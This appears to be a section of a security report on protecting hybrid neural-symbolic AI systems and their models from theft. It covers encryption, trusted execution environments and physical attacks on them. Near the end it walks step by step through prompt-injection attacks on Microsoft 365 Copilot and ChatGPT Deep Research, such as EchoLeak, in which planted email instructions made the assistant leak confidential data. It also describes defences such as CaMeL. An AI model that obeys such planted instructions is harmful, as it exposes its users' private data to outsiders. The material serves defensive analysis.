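1. The employee approves a sequence of instructions, such as "read the March accounts" and "email the report to the finance director". Each instruction comes with the hash of the next one, and the employee signs the head of this chain. If someone later changed an instruction, its hash would no longer match.
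2. The controller checks the signature.
3. It releases one instruction at a time, after checking its hash and making sure that the previous step succeeded.
4. The planner proposes an action, and a verifier compares its details with the released instruction. If the planner has followed the hidden instruction, the recipient doesn't match and the controller refuses to send the email.
5. The system logs each step so that auditors can reconstruct who did what.

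NCS restricts what the planner can do if a hidden instruction misleads it, but doesn't try to prevent the planner from being misled. The researchers tested a prototype on several collections of attacks, including AgentDojo, which tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. They report that the attacks' success rate fell to nearly zero and that the system remained acceptably useful for ordinary tasks.

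The method requires someone to approve the steps in advance, so it excludes agents that choose their tools freely. How well it prevents theft also depends on how precisely the approved instruction specifies the action. If the instruction fixes the recipient of an email but not the text, a misled planner might still send confidential figures to a permitted recipient who should not see them.

### Whether the 2022 statement still holds

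In 2022, Müller and colleagues wrote that no available hybrid system offered an interface secured by authentication and cryptography. This is no longer strictly true. NCS, though only a prototype, uses signatures and hashes to protect the instructions that pass between its neural planner and its symbolic controller.

The statement may have been too sweeping even in 2022, because *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) had already described how ROS 2 could authenticate nodes, control their access and encrypt their messages. Anyone who built a hybrid system with ROS 2 could have secured the topics between its network and its planner.

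NCS controls the planner's actions, and ROS 2 permissions control messages between nodes, but the interface in the BSI study also lets callers read and change the models. Neither NCS nor ROS 2 permissions would stop an administrator from copying a weight file. Developers now have tools to secure much of the traffic in a hybrid system, but these two do not provide the complete secured interface that Müller and colleagues called for.

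### Thieves with valid credentials

Authentication cannot stop a permitted user from copying what they are allowed to read. The accounts that Chinese companies allegedly used for distillation had valid logins, even if the names on them were false. Linwei Ding, the convicted former Google engineer, was allowed to open the files he copied.

A stolen credential gives an outsider the same advantage. The Cloud Security Alliance notes in *Designing prompt injection resilient LLMs* that language-model systems often authenticate a caller by a token or a key to an online service, and that the key works for anyone who has it. Panfilov and colleagues found 62 such keys in published agent sessions. In *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026), Computer Weekly expects attackers to target the credentials, cloud services and update channels behind robots. A thief may also be able to forge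 an attestation, the signed statement that a computer's hardware produces to verify its software.

Malicious software can use a person's access without stealing a password. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes a case from late 2022 in which someone published a harmful package under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a framework for building neural networks. Some developers' computers installed the package automatically, and it sent out usernames, system settings and files from their home directories. It ran with the developers' own rights, so checking their identity would not have caught it.

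Smith and Ingram also report that researchers found more than 100 malicious models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early 2024. Loading such a model can run hidden code. If a developer installed one in the invented car, its hidden code would run as the learner, the only role that can read the weights.

### Rate limits, logs and anomaly detection

Since a valid login proves so little about a caller's intentions, operators also watch and limit what callers do. A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given period. If a thief needs N answers and has k accounts, each limited to r answers a day, the theft takes at least

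N / (r × k) days

At 1,000 answers a day per account, a thief who needs a million answers would take 1,000 days with one account but only 10 days with 100. A rate limit on a public service is therefore only as effective as the provider's ability to stop people from opening more accounts. Even with one account, a thief could collect as many examples in a day as Muennighoff and colleagues' best small training set contained.

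On the inner link of a hybrid system, the thief can't open more accounts, because there is only one planner. But the planner makes about 175 requests a second at HyLEAP's measured rate. If the carmaker set the request limit 20% higher, at 210 a second, a thief who had stolen the planner's key could add 35 requests a second and collect 126,000 values an hour without exceeding it.

Logs can help the owner find out which account took what and cancel its access, although they do not stop a theft. They work best if each person and component has its own credentials, since a log entry for a shared maintenance account doesn't identify the person who used it. A log of the states and values would also be worth stealing, so the carmaker could record only the caller, the time and the function. Investigators would then not know exactly which data the thief had taken.

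Anomaly detection looks for unusual behaviour in such records. Müller and colleagues write that it "could contribute" to preventing attackers from probing a network, but they did not test this. Detection is difficult for a public service because most of its customers are honest. Suppose 10 of 10,000 customers are thieves, and a detector catches 90% of thieves but flags 1% of honest customers. It would flag 9 thieves and about 100 honest customers, so blocking every flagged account would mostly block honest customers.

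The detector might do better inside a car, where normal traffic is more regular. The planner's requests concern states close to the car's current position, so a series of requests about a street in another city would be suspicious, as would any request while the car is parked and switched off. This would catch a thief who uses the planner's key to send new requests, but not one who has broken into the planner's computer and only copies its requests and the answers, because the network would receive the same traffic as before.

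## Encryption: what it hides and what it leaves visible

A permission check stops only people who go through the interface. To protect data from someone who taps a cable or removes a disk, the owner has to make it unreadable. Encryption does this by turning readable data (plaintext) into ciphertext, which only the holder of the right key can turn back. Engineers can encrypt data at rest (in storage), in transit (on a link), and in use (while a program computes with it).

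| Protection | Theft it prevents | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| File or disk encryption | Model theft from a stolen disk or a copied file | Any program that may open the file |
| Network encryption | Input and output theft by a listener | The computers at both ends |
| Encrypted link to the GPU | Model theft with a tap like the one in the Hermes attack | Main memory, unless something else protects it |
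| Memory encryption | Reading plaintext off the memory bus | Software with enough rights on the machine |
| Trusted execution environment | All three thefts by the machine's administrator | Some attackers with physical access |
| Computing on encrypted data | Input theft by the server that does the computing | A customer who collects answers |

### Files and disks

Encrypting a weight file adds little delay. At 8 gigabytes per second, a typical speed for an encryption circuit in 2020, a device would decrypt a 14-gigabyte model in less than two seconds, and it would do this only when it starts.

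The difficulty is where to keep the key. A camera or a car has to start without anyone typing in a password, so the key must either be in the device or reach it over a network. If every unit contains the same key, someone who extracts it from one unit can decrypt the files on all the others. A developer can instead keep the key on a server and release it only to a machine that proves it is running the right software in a protected state. The safety of the stored file then depends on that proof.

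Disk encryption does not protect a file from a program that is allowed to open it. A search service decrypts its database of embeddings to use it, so anyone who can query the service without restriction gets the embeddings in plaintext.

### Links

Encrypting HyLEAP's pictures and values with the session key adds almost no delay on a network link. Even a slow circuit, running at 1.5 gigabytes per second, would encrypt one 21,168-byte picture in about 14 microseconds. Forty pictures would add 0.6 milliseconds to a 226-millisecond step, or a quarter of one percent.

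A listener could still count the encrypted messages, just as one can measure the size of a chatbot's encrypted replies. Since HyLEAP's planner can stop its search early, a step with few requests probably means an easy traffic situation. The developer could hide this by adding dummy requests so that every step has the same number.

For the link between processor and GPU, Asad and Grunseid measured a 1 to 3% loss in throughput. This agrees with NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, which advertises a best case of up to 98% of the performance of an unprotected system. Throughput is the number of answers per second, and a server can keep it high by working on many requests at once. A planner that waits for each value before it sends the next state is more sensitive to delay, so a hybrid system with many small messages might lose more.

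The encryption standard for PCIe links has flaws. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* describes cases in which the standard gives designers too little guidance, so a reply could reach the wrong security context or old data could pass as current. The listed severity scores are 1.8 out of 10, partly because an attacker would already need high privileges on the machine.

### Why encrypting an accelerator's memory was costly

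Link encryption ends at the accelerator chip, so it does not cover the bus between that chip and any separate memory chips. If the accelerator keeps the weights in that memory, they cross this bus every time the network runs. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) describes a thief who taps the bus in a device such as a self-driving car and copies the whole model.

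Processors already encrypted their memory without much loss of speed, but GPUs read memory much faster. Zuo and colleagues estimated that a GPU's memory bus usually carries more than 160 gigabytes per second, while an encryption circuit handles about 8. The GPU they simulated had six memory controllers. With one encryption circuit in each, it could encrypt only 48 gigabytes per second, which left most of the bus's capacity unused. Adding more circuits would have taken up scarce space on the chip.

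One study compared two standard encryption methods. Direct encryption uses one key for everything, so the same data always produce the same ciphertext. Counter-mode encryption also mixes in the memory address and a counter that rises with each write, so the same data produce different ciphertext each time. Storing and reading the counters increased memory accesses by 31 to 35%. With either method, three image classifiers took 39 to 60% longer to produce an answer.

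The proposed scheme, SEAL, encrypts only the half of the weights with the largest absolute values in most layers. It also stores each counter next to its data, which avoids the extra accesses. The delay fell to between 5 and 7%.

Encrypting part of a network can fail to hide it if the data entering and leaving that part stays in plaintext. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a secret weight. If a listener sees the input 3 and the output 12, the weight must be 4, even if it was encrypted. SEAL therefore also encrypts the inputs that meet encrypted weights. The listener then learns only that the input times the weight is 12, which could be 3 × 4 or 2 × 6.

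This protection is weaker than full encryption. If multiplying the same hidden input by two hidden weights gives 12 and 20, the weights must be in the ratio 3 to 5. Real layers add many such products together, which prevents this simple division, but the secrecy of the weights then depends on that addition as well as on the cipher.

Zuo and colleagues tested SEAL against a thief who keeps the readable weights and trains the missing ones on the device's answers. The original classifiers were about 94% accurate. When SEAL encrypted at least 40% of the weights, the thief's copy was hardly better than one built without any stolen weights, which was about 75% accurate. Memory encryption cannot reduce the copy's accuracy below that level, because the thief can reach it using only the device's ordinary answers.

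The gap in speed has grown since then. An H100's memory delivers about 3,350 gigabytes per second, and encrypting that much data would take more than 400 of the circuits in the simulation. Nvidia's large data-centre GPUs reduce the need for memory encryption by placing the memory in the same package as the processor, where a tap is much harder to attach than on an open circuit board. Most cheaper GPUs still have separate memory chips.

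According to *YAVIN* (2026), main processors from Intel and AMD encrypt their memory bus with AES-XTS, using a circuit built into the memory controller. Support in consumer products is less dependable. Roach's *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* (2026) reports that AMD has promised to restore a memory encryption feature that a firmware update quietly removed from some of its consumer chips. A developer who relied on that feature in a licensed device could have lost it through a routine update.

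### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Memory encryption alone doesn't keep out the machine's administrator, because the processor decrypts the data for any program allowed to read it. A trusted execution environment adds access control inside the processor, so even the operating system can't read the protected program's memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of these environments as separating three roles: the cloud provider runs the processor, the chip's manufacturer secures it, and the customer controls the data.

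Early versions protected a small part of one program. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others.

A customer can't see from a distance whether the protection is on, so the hardware signs an attestation of the software it is running and its protected state. A developer could use one to deliver a model like this:

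1. The developer sends the customer an encrypted weight file.
2. The customer's machine starts the developer's program in a trusted execution environment.
3. The processor measures the program, by calculating a hash of it, and signs the result with an attestation key.
4. The developer's server checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's manufacturer, and compares the hash with that of the genuine program.
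5. If both are correct, the server sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected program.

The customer can use the model without seeing its weights, but the weights stay hidden only if the attestation key stays secret. Anyone who has that key can sign a false statement, receive the decryption key in an ordinary program and copy the model.

### How equal ciphertexts leak

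AES-XTS uses the memory address but no counter, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext as long as the key stays the same. Encryption with this property is called deterministic.

Suppose a network classifies what is in front of a car and writes one of four labels to the same place in memory each time. The table shows seven writes with invented ciphertexts.

| Write | Label | Deterministic encryption | Encryption with a counter |
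|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 7F | 7F |
| 2 | Nothing | 7F | C2 |
| 3 | Pedestrian | A3 | 19 |
| 4 | Bicycle | 4E | E6 |
| 5 | Pedestrian | A3 | 5B |
| 6 | Car | D0 | 88 |
| 7 | Nothing | 7F | 31 |

A listener who sees only the third column can tell that the first, second and last labels were the same. If they were also watching the street at the third write, they know that A3 means a pedestrian and can recognise every later pedestrian without the key. Someone who owns the device can show it one example of each label and build a complete dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings. These methods don't work on the fourth column, because no ciphertext repeats.

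A dictionary attack works only if there are few possible values. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight 16-bit weights, which have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations. Nobody could list them all, so deterministic encryption protects a weight file much better than it protects a short label.

A secret key is too long to guess, but a program may use it in small pieces. When a processor signs a statement, it reads a secret number a few bits at a time and uses each piece to choose an entry from a table. If the table has four entries, someone who recognises the ciphertext of the chosen entry learns two bits. After 128 such steps, they would know a 256-bit number and could calculate the signing key from it and the finished signature.

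### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues turned this leak into a practical attack. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work's estimate, and worked on DDR5, the kind of memory in current servers. The attacker needs physical access to the machine and control of its operating system.

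Chuang and colleagues attacked Intel's attestation first. Both TDX and the older SGX rely on one small Intel program that holds a certified key. They recovered this key from a single signing operation on a machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They could then sign statements for any program on any computer, including programs with no protection. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the attack took about 15 minutes and that one forged statement contained nonsensical measurements but still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

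The attack also undermined the protection of Nvidia's GPUs, although the researchers had not broken into one. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that Nvidia's scheme relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor. Chuang and colleagues forged the attestation for that virtual machine and presented a genuine GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. A programming-notebook tool and a language-model service then passed Nvidia's check while running without protection. Users of such a service would have had every reason to think that nobody could read their prompts.

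AMD's newest processors hide the ciphertext from other software on the machine, which stops software from compiling a dictionary. But the memory bus still carries the ciphertext, and Chuang and colleagues used it to extract signing keys from a program inside a protected AMD virtual machine. They also took a secret directly from a blockchain network's protected Intel program without using the stolen attestation key, so better protection of attestation keys would not be enough.

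Intel's older consumer version of SGX varied its encryption with every write, but it covered at most 512 megabytes. Intel dropped this variation in the server version so that it could cover up to a terabyte. Zuo and colleagues had faced the same choice for GPUs. Their design needs 8 bytes of counter for each 128 bytes of data, or more than 60 gigabytes for a terabyte of memory.

### The manufacturers' reply

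Neither manufacturer offered a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains its earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. In a separate explanation (2025), Intel concedes that its memory encryption gives only limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and no protection against changed or replayed data. Intel had written the same in 2021, so the exclusion predates the attack.

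Whether it is reasonable to exclude physical attacks depends on who has the machine. A company that rents a protected server from a large cloud provider is most likely to be attacked by intruders who get in over the network, other customers on the same hardware, or an administrator working remotely. None of them can attach a device to the memory. The developer at Ritual lists armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control at a Google data centre. This customer therefore keeps most of the protection even with physical attacks excluded.

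Encryption offers much less if the customer wants protection from the provider, which sellers of confidential computing often promise. A technician with access to the racks may need only minutes to carry out an attack. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) also mentions tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities. If a model runs in several data centres, its secrecy depends on the least guarded one.

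For a licensed device in a customer's building, the exclusion rules out the attacker the developer has to fear. The customer owns the machine and can work on it unguarded for weeks. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the licence may cost up to a million dollars a year, which is a thousand times the price of a $1,000 device. A trusted execution environment still stops an employee who copies files over the office network, but the developer shouldn't count on it to keep the weights from a determined owner.

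Few customers would risk a lawsuit, and fewer still if the licence gave the developer the right to inspect the device. The attack also requires unusual skills, but this matters less than it did, because one skilled person can extract the model once and pass it to any number of others.

### Repairs and new attacks in 2026

No update can repair the processors already in use. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, new microcode (the software inside a processor) cannot change the memory encryption circuit. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considered a robust hardware fix unrealistic as of September 2026. In October, Intel announced that it would drop SGX after its next server generation and concentrate on TDX (Tom's Hardware, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). That change will not fix the problem, because TDX has the same weakness.

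The practical response has been to check who holds the machine. In Sakurai's scheme, an organisation issues a certificate for the unique number of each processor it runs. A customer checks the usual attestation, then checks that the processor's number appears in such a certificate. An attestation forged with a key stolen from a machine outside the organisation fails, because the key belongs to a processor the organisation hasn't certified. The extra check took about five milliseconds. Intel supplies a similar feature for its own processors, and AMD has one for registered cloud providers.

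These certificates help the customer of a well-guarded cloud but not the developer with a licensed device, since the certificate would only confirm that the machine belongs to the suspected thief. They also change the purpose of attestation. VentureBeat praised encrypted servers because customers can verify them cryptographically instead of relying on contractual trust in the provider, whereas ownership certificates let customers verify cryptographically which provider they are trusting.

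The attacks have become cheaper and more powerful. In September 2026, De Meulemeester and colleagues presented a device whose parts cost $159. It blocks selected writes to memory rather than reading the encrypted traffic. The processor then reads old data and cannot detect this, because the encryption does not show whether data are current. The researchers compare this encryption to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates.

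On Intel TDX, they used this to give their own virtual machine the attestation of a trusted one. They also put a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and copied its memory in plaintext, which would include the weights of any model running there. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) notes that this second result applies to TDX's default mode. The forged attestation also worked in Intel's stricter mode, which checks memory for tampering.

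Some attacks need no physical access, so the manufacturers cannot exclude them on that ground. *Mior* (2026) and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describe ways to defeat AMD's protection with software alone. The first attack lets a malicious host read protected memory and forge attestations, and the second extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of an older processor generation.

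The connection between the customer and the protected program is another weak point. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). In all seven, an attacker could show the customer a genuine server's attestation while the customer encrypted the data for a different machine. The flaw affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

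Encrypted memory still reveals which addresses a program uses. A language model first splits the prompt into tokens, and the memory it reads while doing so depends on the words. In a study called TDXRay, researchers recovered prompts from a protected virtual machine by recording these accesses. AMD's reply, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), leaves the defence to software developers, advising them not to let secret data determine which memory a program reads. That is practical for a short cryptographic routine but takes a lot of work for the developer of an AI system.

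Amir's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (2026) reports that AMD is building protection into the back of the silicon for devices outside data centres. This makes the chip harder to attack physically, but a memory bus outside the chip would still need its own encryption.

### The party that has to decrypt

Link encryption can hide the planner's states from an outside listener, but it can't prevent theft by whoever runs the network that receives them. The network must decrypt each state to estimate its value.

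Even strong encryption on the link does not hide the data from the component that receives it. This hardly matters in a car, where both components belong to the same owner. But if the network runs on another company's server, that company can try to reconstruct the inputs from the features, or keep the states and values as training data.

Encryption also does not hide the answers from an intruder in the planner's computer or from someone distilling the model through a paid account, since both read them after decryption.

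When the recipient is untrusted, the usual defense is a trusted execution environment on the server. The protected program decrypts the data, and the server's operator sees only ciphertext unless they tap the memory bus.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets the server calculate with ciphertexts without decrypting them, and only the client can read the result. In a toy version, a client hides the pixels 7 and 3 by multiplying both by a secret number, 5, and sends 35 and 15. The server applies its layer's weights, 2 and 4, and gets 2 × 35 + 4 × 15 = 130. The client divides by 5 and gets 26, the same result the layer would have produced from the original pixels (2 × 7 + 4 × 3).

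This toy scheme is insecure because 35 and 15 have the same ratio as the original pixels. Real schemes add random noise to every ciphertext. The noise grows with each multiplication, so the server has to refresh the ciphertext, a slow step, before the noise becomes too large for the result to be decrypted correctly. The schemes most often used for neural networks support only addition and multiplication, so engineers have to approximate functions such as ReLU with these two operations.

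The method is accurate enough to be useful but very slow. In *Low Latency Privacy Preserving Inference* (2019), Brutzkus, Gilad-Bachrach and Elisha classified one encrypted handwritten digit in 2.2 seconds. At that speed, an average sudoku with 36 filled cells would take about 80 seconds, which some players might accept. In *THOR* (2024), Moon, Yoo and colleagues needed about ten minutes on a GPU to run BERT-base, a small language model, on 128 encrypted tokens. Without encryption, a GPU does this in a few milliseconds, so encryption made it roughly a hundred thousand times slower.

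Researchers keep reducing these times, and specialized chips may reduce them much further. But HyLEAP's planner needs about forty values in 226 milliseconds, or one every 5.7 milliseconds. Even the digit classifier would have to run almost 400 times faster to keep up, and HyLEAP's network requires far more computation. Homomorphic encryption is not yet realistic for a hybrid system that runs in real time, but it could suit a hospital that sends a few scans a day and can wait for the results.

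This encryption protects the client's data but not the operator's model. The server's operator learns neither the input nor the answer, which prevents input theft and output theft at the server. The client still receives readable answers and can train a surrogate on them, and the operator would find this harder to notice because it can't read the requests.

### Features sent by radio

A radio link is easier to intercept than a cable, since anyone in range can receive the signal. The usual protection is encryption, as on a network. The sender turns the data into bits, encrypts them, adds extra bits so the receiver can correct errors, and transmits the result.

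Semantic communication can depart from this order. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses*, describe it as sending the meaning a task requires instead of reproducing every bit. A learned encoder turns a picture or sentence into features, and a learned decoder recovers what the task needs. In some designs, such as DeepJSCC for images, the encoder's output goes directly over the radio channel, with no separate steps for compression and error correction.

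Such a design tolerates interference well. If the sender transmits the feature 0.62 and noise turns it into 0.60, the decoder's picture becomes only slightly worse. Ordinary encryption would remove this tolerance. With AES-XTS, for example, a single wrong bit in the ciphertext scrambles a whole 16-byte block after decryption, so the receiver needs perfect reception again. Shuffling the features or flipping their signs in a secret pattern would preserve the tolerance, but shuffling has already proved reversible for image patches.

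Without encryption, a listener receives the features with some added noise, which prevents reconstruction only if it is strong. The listener also needs the decoder, but every legitimate receiver has a copy, so one stolen phone may be enough to read many people's transmissions. In other systems, the encoder reduces a sentence to triplets from a knowledge graph, such as "pedestrian, crosses, street", which a listener can read without any reconstruction. Because these triplets are short symbolic messages, the sender can encrypt them in the ordinary way and lose very little.

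Zhang and colleagues call encryption necessary but insufficient for semantic communication, because an attacker can poison the training data or desynchronize the two sides' shared knowledge without touching an encrypted message. These are attacks on integrity, and they don't show that encryption fails against an eavesdropper. When the sender transmits features as encrypted bits, an eavesdropper is no better off than on any other encrypted link, and the main danger is again the receiver who holds the key.

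## Trusted input sources and fewer interfaces

For HyLEAP, Müller and colleagues recommend "trustworthy input data sources" as well as authentication and encryption. It is not obvious how trusted sources would prevent theft, because checking where data come from does not stop anyone from reading them. A planner can verify that every pedestrian position comes from the car's own sensors while an eavesdropper intercepts the same positions on the link.

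The study makes this recommendation in its entry on manipulating HyLEAP's model, where its purpose is clear. It helps against theft only if the thief has to send input to the system or pose as one of its components.

In query-based extraction, a thief may need far fewer answers if they can choose the inputs, as with the car's braking threshold. If the planner accepts positions only from the car's own sensors, the thief can't submit made-up pedestrian positions and has to wait for real pedestrians. This restriction helps less when the output is a number, and not at all on a public service, where customers legitimately supply the inputs.

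A thief may also make a component exchange data with the wrong machine by changing an IP address or redirecting a socket (one end of a network connection), as the BSI study describes. If HyLEAP's planner were connected to a thief's computer instead of the neural network, it would send the thief its pictures of simulated states. Mutual authentication exposes the thief's computer, but it has to happen before the planner sends any data. If the planner only checked the signatures on replies, it would already have sent at least one picture by the time the first check failed.

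Neither check detects a thief who diverts a copy of the stream, which is how one of the study's entries describes input theft. The intended recipient still receives the full stream and responds as usual, so only encryption helps.

Finally, an attacker can plant instructions in the input of a system that contains a language model. If the model follows them, it may send out the system's data. Manipulation then leads to theft, while the BSI study mostly describes theft as preparation for manipulation. Keeping text from untrusted sources away from the model prevents theft through planted instructions.

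### Checking a sensor message

A planner can check its sensors' messages if each sensor, such as the left front camera, has its own private key and a certificate that identifies it.

Suppose a distance sensor signs its measurements with a toy version of a common signature scheme. Everyone knows the numbers 33 and 3, but only the sensor knows the number 7. To send a message, the sensor does the following:

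1. It adds up the numbers in the message, divides the sum by 33 and keeps the remainder.
2. It raises this remainder to the 7th power and divides by 33 again. The new remainder is the signature.

The planner raises the signature to the 3rd power and divides by 33. If nobody has changed the message, the remainder is the same as in the first step. Each message also contains a counter, which must be higher than the last one the planner accepted.

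Sensor 4 reports in its 118th message that a pedestrian is 12 metres away. The sum is 4 + 118 + 12 = 134, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. The signature is the remainder of 2⁷ = 128 divided by 33, which is 29. The planner calculates 29³ = 24,389, which also leaves a remainder of 2, matching that of the sum.

| Message | Counter | Distance | Signature | Remainder from message | Remainder from signature | Last accepted counter | Result |
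|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 118 | 12 m | 29 | 2 | 2 | 117 | Accepted |
| Replayed later | 118 | 12 m | 29 | 2 | 2 | 121 | Rejected, old counter |
| Altered distance | 118 | 40 m | 29 | 30 | 2 | 117 | Rejected, wrong signature |
| Replayed with a new counter | 122 | 12 m | 29 | 6 | 2 | 121 | Rejected, wrong signature |

The toy scheme is easy to cheat because a message with counter 122 and a distance of 8 metres also adds up to 134, so the old signature would fit it. Real schemes use much larger numbers and replace the sum with a hash, and nobody can find a second message with the same hash.

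A counter doesn't detect delay, because an attacker could hold back a series of messages and deliver them in order a few seconds later, when the pedestrian has moved. The sensor can therefore add the time to each message, and the planner can reject any message more than, say, a tenth of a second old. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car moves 1.4 metres in that time. The time check works only if the two clocks agree. The planner must also keep the last counter value when it restarts, or agree on a new key with the sensor. Otherwise it would accept old messages again.

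### From the sensor to the planner

The planner often receives processed data instead of the measurement itself. For example, an object detector may turn a camera picture into a list of objects and sign the list, but its signature doesn't show which picture it used. A provenance record can show this. Each program signs an entry containing the hashes of the data it received and produced, so an investigator can trace the list back to the camera. The same records would be useful for training data, which, as Müller and colleagues point out, companies often obtain from external parties.

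A symbolic component can also check whether an input makes sense. In the BSI study's example, stickers on a speed limit sign cause a network to report a stop sign on a highway. The symbolic component could recognise from its rules that this is impossible and raise an alarm. The study also mentions a system by Yang and colleagues that reasons about the objects in a picture. If an image classifier reports a "cat" with doors on its side, hovering above train tracks, an attack probably caused the error. But in 2022, Müller and colleagues wrote that hybrid methods did not yet include such checks, although a few pointed in that direction.

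Such a check might also catch a thief looking for the braking threshold. If the invented pedestrian jumped from 32 to 48 metres between two of HyLEAP's steps, it would appear to move at about 71 metres a second. A patient thief could get around the check by moving the pedestrian at walking pace.

None of this stops the owner of a device from holding a screen in front of its camera, which would then sign an authentic image of whatever the screen shows. If the screen shows a street, a second sensor, such as radar, might detect a flat surface half a metre away.

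Signed inputs could still make some attacks by an owner harder. When Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from a chip's radiation, they chose the inputs themselves and set most of them to zero. If the device accepted only signed pictures from its own camera, a thief would have to get the camera to produce those exact values despite the noise in real photographs.

### EchoLeak

A language model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text, so it can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this confusion.

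EchoLeak was a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how an outsider could have used it:

1. The outsider sends the employee an email that contains instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email together with internal documents.
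3. Copilot follows the instructions and puts confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's software tries to load the image, and this request delivers the details to the outsider's server.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for planted instructions, its filter for links to outside websites, and its list of the sites from which Copilot's answers could load images. It evaded the list by sending the request to a permitted Microsoft service, which then contacted the outsider's server.

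Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before Aim published the details in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now removes embedded images and certain kinds of links from outside content. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

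*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw that researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak, a later attack, the first known prompt injection to extract data from an AI system in commercial use, but it may have been the first only among those that needed no click.

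Similar flaws have kept appearing since the EchoLeak fix. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported one that could have exposed Copilot data after a single click. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* described another in August.

On 3 December, researchers at Cato AI Labs disclosed three more attacks, which they call ReLeak. Each began with an email that the victim did not have to open. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that the attacks could send data out through an image address, a link in a saved file, or code. Microsoft had patched all three by 15 November, and the researchers knew of no real-world use of them. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*,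 writes that the same team had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier and now thinks "too little progress has been made".

The repeated patches suggest that Microsoft has been blocking individual routes for data to leave, while Copilot can still follow a stranger's instructions. Other companies' assistants have had the same weakness. In ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research tool send data from the user's inbox to an attacker. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the tool sent this data from the service's own servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it.

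### Trusted senders and untrusted text

In the EchoLeak attack, the employee had logged in, Copilot had permission to read the mailbox, and the mailbox supplied a genuine email, so the attacker did not need to impersonate anyone. A mailbox can reliably supply the emails it has received, but those emails may come from strangers.

A signature on the email would only have confirmed who sent it. A list of approved senders would have stopped a stranger's email, but not one forwarded by a colleague or sent from a supplier's hijacked account. Similarly, a trustworthy camera can send an accurate picture of a sign with instructions written on it.

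It is safer to label each passage by its original author and keep the label when a program copies or summarises the text. If an assistant combines an internal sales report with a stranger's email, its answer should count as both confidential and untrusted, and the software should not automatically send any of it outside the organisation. But many internal documents quote outsiders, so a strict rule would soon restrict most of what the assistant can do.

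Labels also need something to enforce them. Reddy and Gujral suggest marking outside text and telling the model not to follow instructions in it. That would help, but it relies on the model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

*Prompt Injection 2.0* (McHugh, Šekrst and Cefalu, 2025) describes a stricter approach, CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text separate from the logic that decides what the system does. A symbolic component, a Python interpreter, enforces the separation. If a user asks for a summary of today's emails, the system plans its steps from that request before it reads any email. An instruction planted in an email could still distort the summary, but it could not add a step that contacts an outside server.

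CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. That drop seems reasonable for an assistant that can read a company's confidential files, though McHugh and colleagues note that some side channels remain.

Many hybrid systems can use a simpler defence. Wherever a component needs only a number or a choice from a fixed list, the developer can make it reject all other input, whoever sent it. For example, HyLEAP's planner takes four numbers from the network, so it could reject any text sent in their place.

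### One block instead of many programs

The BSI study also proposes removing links altogether. To protect against manipulation, Müller and colleagues suggest building a hybrid system as a "monolithic block" so that nobody can interfere with the exchange between its components. For CriSGen, they also suggest merging only the symbolic programs, to prevent someone from intercepting the training scenes. They call this the "only remedy".

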